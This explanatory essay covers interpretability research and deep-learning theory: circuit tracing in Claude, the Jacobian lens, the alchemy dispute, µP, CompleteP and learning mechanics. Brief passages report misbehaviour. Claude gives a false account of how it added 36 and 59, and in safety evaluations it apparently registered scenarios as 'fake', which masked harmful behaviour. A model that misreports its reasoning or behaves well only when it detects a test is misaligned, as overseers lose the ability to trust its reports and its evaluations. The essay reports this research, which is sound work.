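The disagreement is partly about how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the numbers inside the networks, while Zhong and colleagues mainly compared the output scores, which did differ. Zhong and colleagues measured what fraction of the variation in a network's scores for right answers was unrelated to the gap between the inputs. The fraction was 0.17 for their Pizza example and 0.85 for their Clock example. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports fractions of 0.976 to 0.990 for networks trained with several learning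 rules, so not every network produces Pizza-like scores. It also warns that the two formulas overlap. The Clock's waves account for 81% of the variation in an artificial Pizza pattern, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for either method.

Circles, or shapes built from them, turn up often enough to be a sensible first guess about a new network. But researchers can't tell from the architecture alone how a network will combine them, and they still disagree about what some of these networks do, even though they can inspect every parameter.

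### Tracing circuits in Claude

A language model is much harder to analyse, partly because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers got around this by training a more interpretable substitute to imitate the model's feed-forward networks. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many match a recognisable idea, such as "Texas" or "ends in 6".

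For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of the features that influenced the answer and how those features affected each other. The graph describes the substitute rather than Claude, so they then strengthen or suppress the same features in Claude and check whether its output changes as expected. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a range of tasks in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

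#### 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths and combines the results to get 95. One path estimates the sum, using features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" and "the sum is near 92". The other computes the last digit, using a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that activates one for "ends in 5".

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

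The last-digit feature was also active in unexpected places. In one list of scientific references, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the prediction to 1998, so the feature was contributing to the answer.

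#### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected Claude to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit".

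They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that such features can steer a whole line. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so it is less clear how often Claude plans this way by itself. The substitute may have lacked features for the other words, or Claude may not always plan.

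#### How much the method explains

The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published cases come from these successes, and Lindsey and colleagues write that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method also takes the attention weights from the original model as given, so it can't explain why Claude attends to one word rather than another. This left a gap even in the simple task of finding the opposite of "small", where an important step seemed to work by changing what the model attended to.

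Other researchers have found circles in Llama, a larger model. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama uses the same base-10 machinery for months, weekdays and hours, rather than a circle of 12 for months and a circle of 7 for weekdays, as the small networks might suggest. One of its units responds to both 06:00 and 16:00. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) lists the periods of the circles as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and warns that the phrase "the addition circuit" obscures several interacting mechanisms. Claude's use of two paths to add 36 and 59 is consistent with this.

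### Words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Anthropic, tries to identify which concepts a model has ready to put into words at a given moment, rather than tracing one answer. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens, which turns the numbers on the main path into an early prediction of the next token.

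At each layer, they measured how a small change in those numbers affects what the model writes at that position or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. Applying the average to a new prompt gives a ranked list of words the model is inclined to produce at some point, even if it never does. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

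They use the name "J-space" for the part of the model's internal activity that these words capture. When they suppressed it, according to Anthropic's summary, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more advanced reasoning. During some safety evaluations, the lens picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour that had stayed hidden.

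Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. The lens is also unreliable in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool. The work received some outside scrutiny before publication from Dehaene and Naccache (2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*), and their questions led to some changes.

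### Explaining one behaviour and listing them all

The modular addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run it on every one and check their explanation against all the outputs. This makes explaining the network's behaviour almost the same task as listing what it can do.

Circuit tracing works on one prompt at a time, and a language model with GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Somebody has to choose which ones to trace, so the method can show how Claude plans a rhyme only after somebody thinks to ask for a poem. It also starts from the finished model, so it doesn't explain how training produced the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues did explain this for their circles, and others have done so for induction heads in a simplified transformer.

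Researchers can understand what a part of a network computes without knowing everything the network uses it for. They could have worked out from the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature that it would help with sums. By looking through texts in which it was active, they learned that it also helps to date journal volumes. A skill such as building exploits presumably depends on many such parts, in combinations that nobody has catalogued.

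The Jacobian lens requires fewer assumptions about what to look for, because it ranks every token in the vocabulary. It could therefore reveal something researchers had not thought to test. But it shows the concepts active while the model processes a particular text, so it may miss skills that the text doesn't require.

Finding a mechanism can therefore show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues write that if a safety check using their method found nothing wrong with a model, that should only slightly reduce the suspicion that the model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed the problem.

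## From the alchemy dispute to a proposed theory of learning

A theory of learning would let researchers use the architecture, the data and the training rule to calculate what training will produce, whereas circuit analysis works backwards from a finished network. Nobody has a theory of learning for large networks, and researchers have argued for years about how much that matters.

### The alchemy dispute

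In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had published ten years earlier. Rahimi complained in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that engineers relied on a growing stock of tricks that worked well but that few people could explain.

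One of their examples was batch normalisation, which had helped engineers train networks of a few dozen layers. Rahimi and Recht admitted in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they did not understand it, although it "works amazingly well in practice". They also described how trial and error can mislead. Engineers adjust an architecture until gradient descent can train it. A better training method may then reduce the training error faster but do worse on new examples, because nobody adjusted the architecture to suit it.

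Yann LeCun of Facebook called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before their theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He added that demanding theory first had already done harm, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years when nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks often worked. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere.

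Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn how the small building blocks work instead of hearing only about entire models. He wasn't asking for more mathematics, writing that "math for math's sake won't help." In 2018, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues suggested specific habits, such as ablations and basic checks of an algorithm's results.

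The two sides were closer than their language suggests. The neglect of neural networks is a good argument against rejecting methods that nobody can explain, but Rahimi and Recht had not proposed rejecting any. Shazeer's test of gates, which held the number of parameters fixed, comes close to the kind of experiment they wanted, even though he had no theory. Starting under the street light can also be sensible if the aim is to understand the terrain rather than find the keys, as the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* points out. Nanda and colleagues took this approach when they studied modular addition.

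The argument was still going in 2024, when Kolter gave a conference talk called *Is this really science?*, subtitled "A lukewarm defense of alchemy".

### How far the steam engine comparison goes

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. A few decades without a theory of deep learning are therefore poor evidence that there can't be one. As Simon and colleagues point out, thermodynamics later explained much more than engines, and aerodynamics led to better aircraft and a better understanding of birds. But LeCun listed only inventions that were eventually explained by a theory, so his list can't show that this always happens, and alchemists also had useful recipes but no later theory showed how to make gold with them.

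The comparison with steam engines works less well for capabilities. The builders of Watt's engines knew before running them that they would pump water or turn machinery. Engines sometimes failed unexpectedly, for instance when a boiler burst, but nobody had to test one to find out what kinds of task it could do. Anthropic did have to test Mythos Preview to find out how well it could build exploits. Thermodynamics let later engineers calculate how much work they could get from a given amount of heat. A theory of deep learning could similarly let designers calculate how low a loss they can get for their money, but they might still be unable to predict which tasks the model will be able to do.

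### Why the best learning rate changes with width

One theory about the learning rate has already changed how some engineers train networks. Engineers usually find the best rate by trial and error, but running many trials on a very large model is too expensive, so they would like to find it on a small model and reuse it on the large one.

With the usual set-up, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network does not carry over to a much wider one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 images. As the width rose from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate fell roughly tenfold. The rate that suited the narrowest network made the widest one perform very badly or fail to train.

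They explain the problem with a much simpler network, which has *n* hidden units and no non-linearity:

output = (*v*₁*u*₁ + *v*₂*u*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*u*ₙ) × *x*

In the usual set-up, each *u* and *v* starts as a random number, with a typical size of 1 for *u* and 1/√*n* for *v*. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of about 1 at any width.

Gradient descent then changes the parameters in a coordinated way. The gradient for each *v* is proportional to its *u*, and the gradient for each *u* to its *v*. With a learning rate of 1, one step adds θ × *u* to each *v* and θ × *v* to each *u*, where θ is a number that depends on the error and the input. Apart from a smaller term, the output for *x* = 1 changes by

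θ × (sum of all *u*²) + θ × (sum of all *v*²)

Squares can't be negative, so nothing cancels. The first sum is about *n* and the second about 1. If θ is 0.1, the changes are as follows.

| Width | Change from updating the *v*s | Change from updating the *u*s |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| 8,192 | 819 | 0.1 |

With the same learning rate, the wide network's output changes about 32 times as much. Dividing the rate by 32 would correct this, but updating the *u*s would then change the output by only 0.003, so the first layer would hardly learn. No single learning rate suits both layers at every width.

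Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance in transformers. After one training step, the attention scores and next-token scores grew with width, while the embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. A learning rate low enough to control the scores leaves the embeddings of a very wide model almost untrained.

### A separate rule for each kind of layer

The remedy is the maximal update parametrisation, or µP, which adjusts each kind of layer differently as the network gets wider. In the simple network, the *v*s start with a typical size of 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. Their learning rate is divided by *n*, and the learning rate of the *u*s is multiplied by *n*. The two changes in the output are then the same size at any width:

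from the *v*s: (θ / *n*) × (sum of all *u*²) ≈ (θ / *n*) × *n* = θ

from the *u*s: (θ × *n*) × (sum of all *v*²) ≈ (θ × *n*) × (1 / *n*) = θ

Transformers usually train with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, so their rules differ slightly. This is how the settings change when the width rises from 256 to 8,192, a factor of 32.

| Parameters | Learning rate, usual set-up | Learning rate, µP | Starting values, usual set-up | Starting values, µP |
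|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | same | same | same | same |
| Hidden layers | same | ÷ 32 | ÷ 5.7 | ÷ 5.7 |
| Output layer | same | ÷ 32 | ÷ 5.7 | ÷ 32 |

µP also changes attention. Vaswani and colleagues divided each query–key product by √*d*, which keeps its size steady as long as queries and keys are unrelated. Training makes them related, and the product then grows in proportion to *d*, so µP divides by *d*.

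When Yang and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 networks under µP, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

They then tried the method on the GPT-3 design with 6.7 billion parameters. They reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. They tried random combinations of settings on this small model and copied the best one to the large model. The search took 7% as much computation as training the large model. The finished model did better overall than the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and about as well as the one with 13 billion parameters.

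It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the settings. The new model represented the positions of tokens differently from the original. The team's re-run of the original model was supposed to use the new method too, but by mistake it did not. The team also had to train the new model with more precise arithmetic because training kept failing. The new model's loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for the re-run. But it did worse at supplying the last word of a passage when the prompt contained several examples, getting 74.7% correct rather than 77.1%.

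A smaller experiment on translation was better controlled. The team gave each method the same amount of computation and repeated the whole search 25 times. In each search, they could try either 5 combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Searching on the full model gave a median score of 35.00 BLEU. Copying the best of the 64 to the full model under µP gave a median of 35.33. In the usual set-up, training failed with the copied settings.

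µP doesn't cover every setting. Those that mainly prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, also depend on the amount of data and don't transfer reliably. The theory also leaves a puzzle. It shows that the best learning rate must settle down once a network is wide enough, but not that this happens at a width of a few hundred, long before the loss stops improving. If the two settled at the same width, the small model would be as good as the large one, and there would be no reason to train the large one. Yang and colleagues left this unexplained. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly and roughly determine the best settings, but they still describe the explanation as incomplete.

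### Extending the rule to depth

µP alone doesn't keep the best settings stable when engineers add layers. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, addressed this by shrinking what each block adds to the main path:

output = *x* + *F*(*x*) / *m*^α

Here *m* is the number of layers divided by the number in the small model. If the small model has 2 layers and the large one has 128, *m* is 64, so each block's output is divided by 64 if α is 1 and by 8 if α is ½. As with width, the right α depends on whether the changes cancel. Unrelated changes from 64 blocks add up to about 8 times the size of one change, while changes in the same direction add up to 64 times its size.

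Dey and colleagues found that settings transfer across depth when α is 1, and they call this method CompleteP. Yang and others had argued in 2023 that settings can't transfer across depth for any α, and that ½ works best in practice. When α was 1, the best learning rate and the best spread of starting values stayed about the same from 2 to 128 layers, but both shifted when α was ½. With about 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than µP for networks of the best shape, and 34.4% less for networks with 179 layers.

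They attribute the difference partly to lazy learning, in which a layer's parameters change so little that the layer behaves almost like a linear approximation of itself and makes poor use of its non-linearity. According to their analysis, only α = 1 prevents this in every layer as networks get wider and deeper.

Engineers had settled by trial how wide a network should be relative to its depth, and the theory changed their answer. Many designers make a network about 100 times as wide as it is deep, following tests by Kaplan and colleagues. But those tests used the usual set-up, in which the best settings change as layers are added, so the deeper networks were at a disadvantage. With CompleteP, networks only about 10 times as wide as they were deep came close to the best loss.

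### The case for learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, Simon and colleagues argue that results like µP are the beginnings of a general theory. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics used to calculate how things move, and offer five kinds of evidence for it.

| Evidence | One result |
|---|---|
| Simplified networks that people can solve exactly | Deep networks without non-linearities learn the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later |
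| Limits, such as infinite width | The scale of its output determines whether a very wide network learns new internal features or barely changes inside |
| Simple laws found by measurement | The curvature of the loss rises during training and then stays near 2 / learning rate |
| Settings whose effects people can separate | Doubling the learning rate and the batch size, while halving the number of steps, leaves training almost unchanged |
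| Patterns that different networks share | Image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures |

The law about curvature is a good example of what they hope for, because part of it follows from simple arithmetic. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *s*, the gradient is *s* times the distance from the bottom, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance by

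1 − learning rate × *s*

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9. The network jumps to the other side of the valley each time but gets closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and each jump takes it further away. The boundary is a curvature of 20, which is 2 divided by the learning rate.

In real networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, the curvature rises to about this boundary and stays there. It stops rising because the growing jumps push the network towards flatter parts of the loss surface, which lowers the curvature again. Researchers can't yet explain quantitatively, for realistic networks, why the curvature rises to begin with.

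Simon and colleagues also respond to sceptics who say that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. They reply that successful deep networks are recent, that more researchers from other fields now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They accept that today's theory covers objects far simpler than a language model, but argue that theories of small parts can still be useful, as µP is. Others expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that people will probably stay involved in the research, and that anyone overseeing AI systems will need a theory that people can understand.

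They are frank about the present state of the field, writing that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

### Coarse statistics and scaling exponents

Learning mechanics would mainly describe totals and averages, such as the loss or the curvature, just as a theory of gases describes pressure without following each molecule. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics furthest from psychology, so even if their programme succeeds, it may not predict whether the next model will write exploits.

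Researchers also can't yet derive scaling laws from the theory. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, found the exponent of 0.076 in their formula by fitting it to experimental results. Simon and colleagues report some recent progress, but no existing framework can be used to reliably calculate such exponents in advance from the data and the architecture in realistic settings.

Michaud and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that networks learn separate skills in order of usefulness. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the *k*th skill lowers the loss in proportion to 1/*k*², the exponent is 1. An exponent of 0.076 would require 1/*k*^1.076 instead. The idea can therefore fit almost any exponent after the fact. To predict the exponent, researchers would have to measure how quickly usefulness declines from one skill to the next in a collection of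 text before training a network on it.

*thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response by a researcher in the field, explains that such a prediction would be impressive because an exponent is a single number that reflects the data, the architecture and the training method. Getting it right would suggest that a theory had the right basic concepts. The prediction would be less useful in practice, because engineers can already measure exponents on small models.

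### The critics

*Quick Paper Review*, a response posted on the forum LessWrong, finds the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case for a useful or broad one. The reviewer says the theory has mostly explained known facts. The reviewer accepts µP as an exception but says engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from a simple model. The review also reports that engineers who work on language models did not find the academic theory useful, and it objects to the title of Simon and colleagues' paper because learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithm inside any particular network.

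The point about scope is right, and Simon and colleagues largely concede it. The point about µP is weaker. A simple model does explain most of the rule for width, as the network of *u*s and *v*s shows, but Rahimi had asked for simple theorems of this kind. Engineers could in principle have found the same rules by experiment, but they had tuned learning rates for many years without doing so. What engineers told one reviewer is only informal evidence of how widely they use the theory.

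### A theory of data

Another objection is that researchers are studying the wrong thing. A commenter on the review argues that the theory of training is already quite sophisticated, and that its trouble explaining the most advanced language models suggests that a theory of data is missing. Similarly, the commenter says, knowing how a single neuron fires is necessary for understanding the brain but doesn't explain most of its organisation.

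In reply, the reviewer cites a 2016 experiment that supports part of this view. It showed that ordinary networks can learn pictures with random labels. The architecture and training rule can be the same as for correctly labelled pictures, but what the network learns from random labels is useless for labelling new pictures. No theory that leaves out the data can explain that difference. The reviewer argues that researchers have known this for a decade, so the recent failures of theory add little to the case.

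The reviewer also argues that data can't be the whole explanation, since "a rock can't generalize from any amount of pretraining". Chan and colleagues' experiment suggests the same, since recurrent networks did not develop in-context learning when trained on the data that produced it in transformers. This supports Simon and colleagues' view that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of how networks learn from it.

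*thoughts on learning mechanics* reports finding no satisfying theory of data so far. The closest work it identifies assumes that the right answer depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs, which is far simpler than anything in ordinary text.

A theory of data would have to measure how closely tasks are related. The commenter says writing Ruby code obviously has more in common with writing Python code than with designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how anyone could work this out from the loss on each task. Without such a measure, capabilities are harder to forecast. Carlini and colleagues linked Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws to its skill at repairing them only after seeing the results. To predict the link, they would have needed to know how much of one skill carries over to the other.
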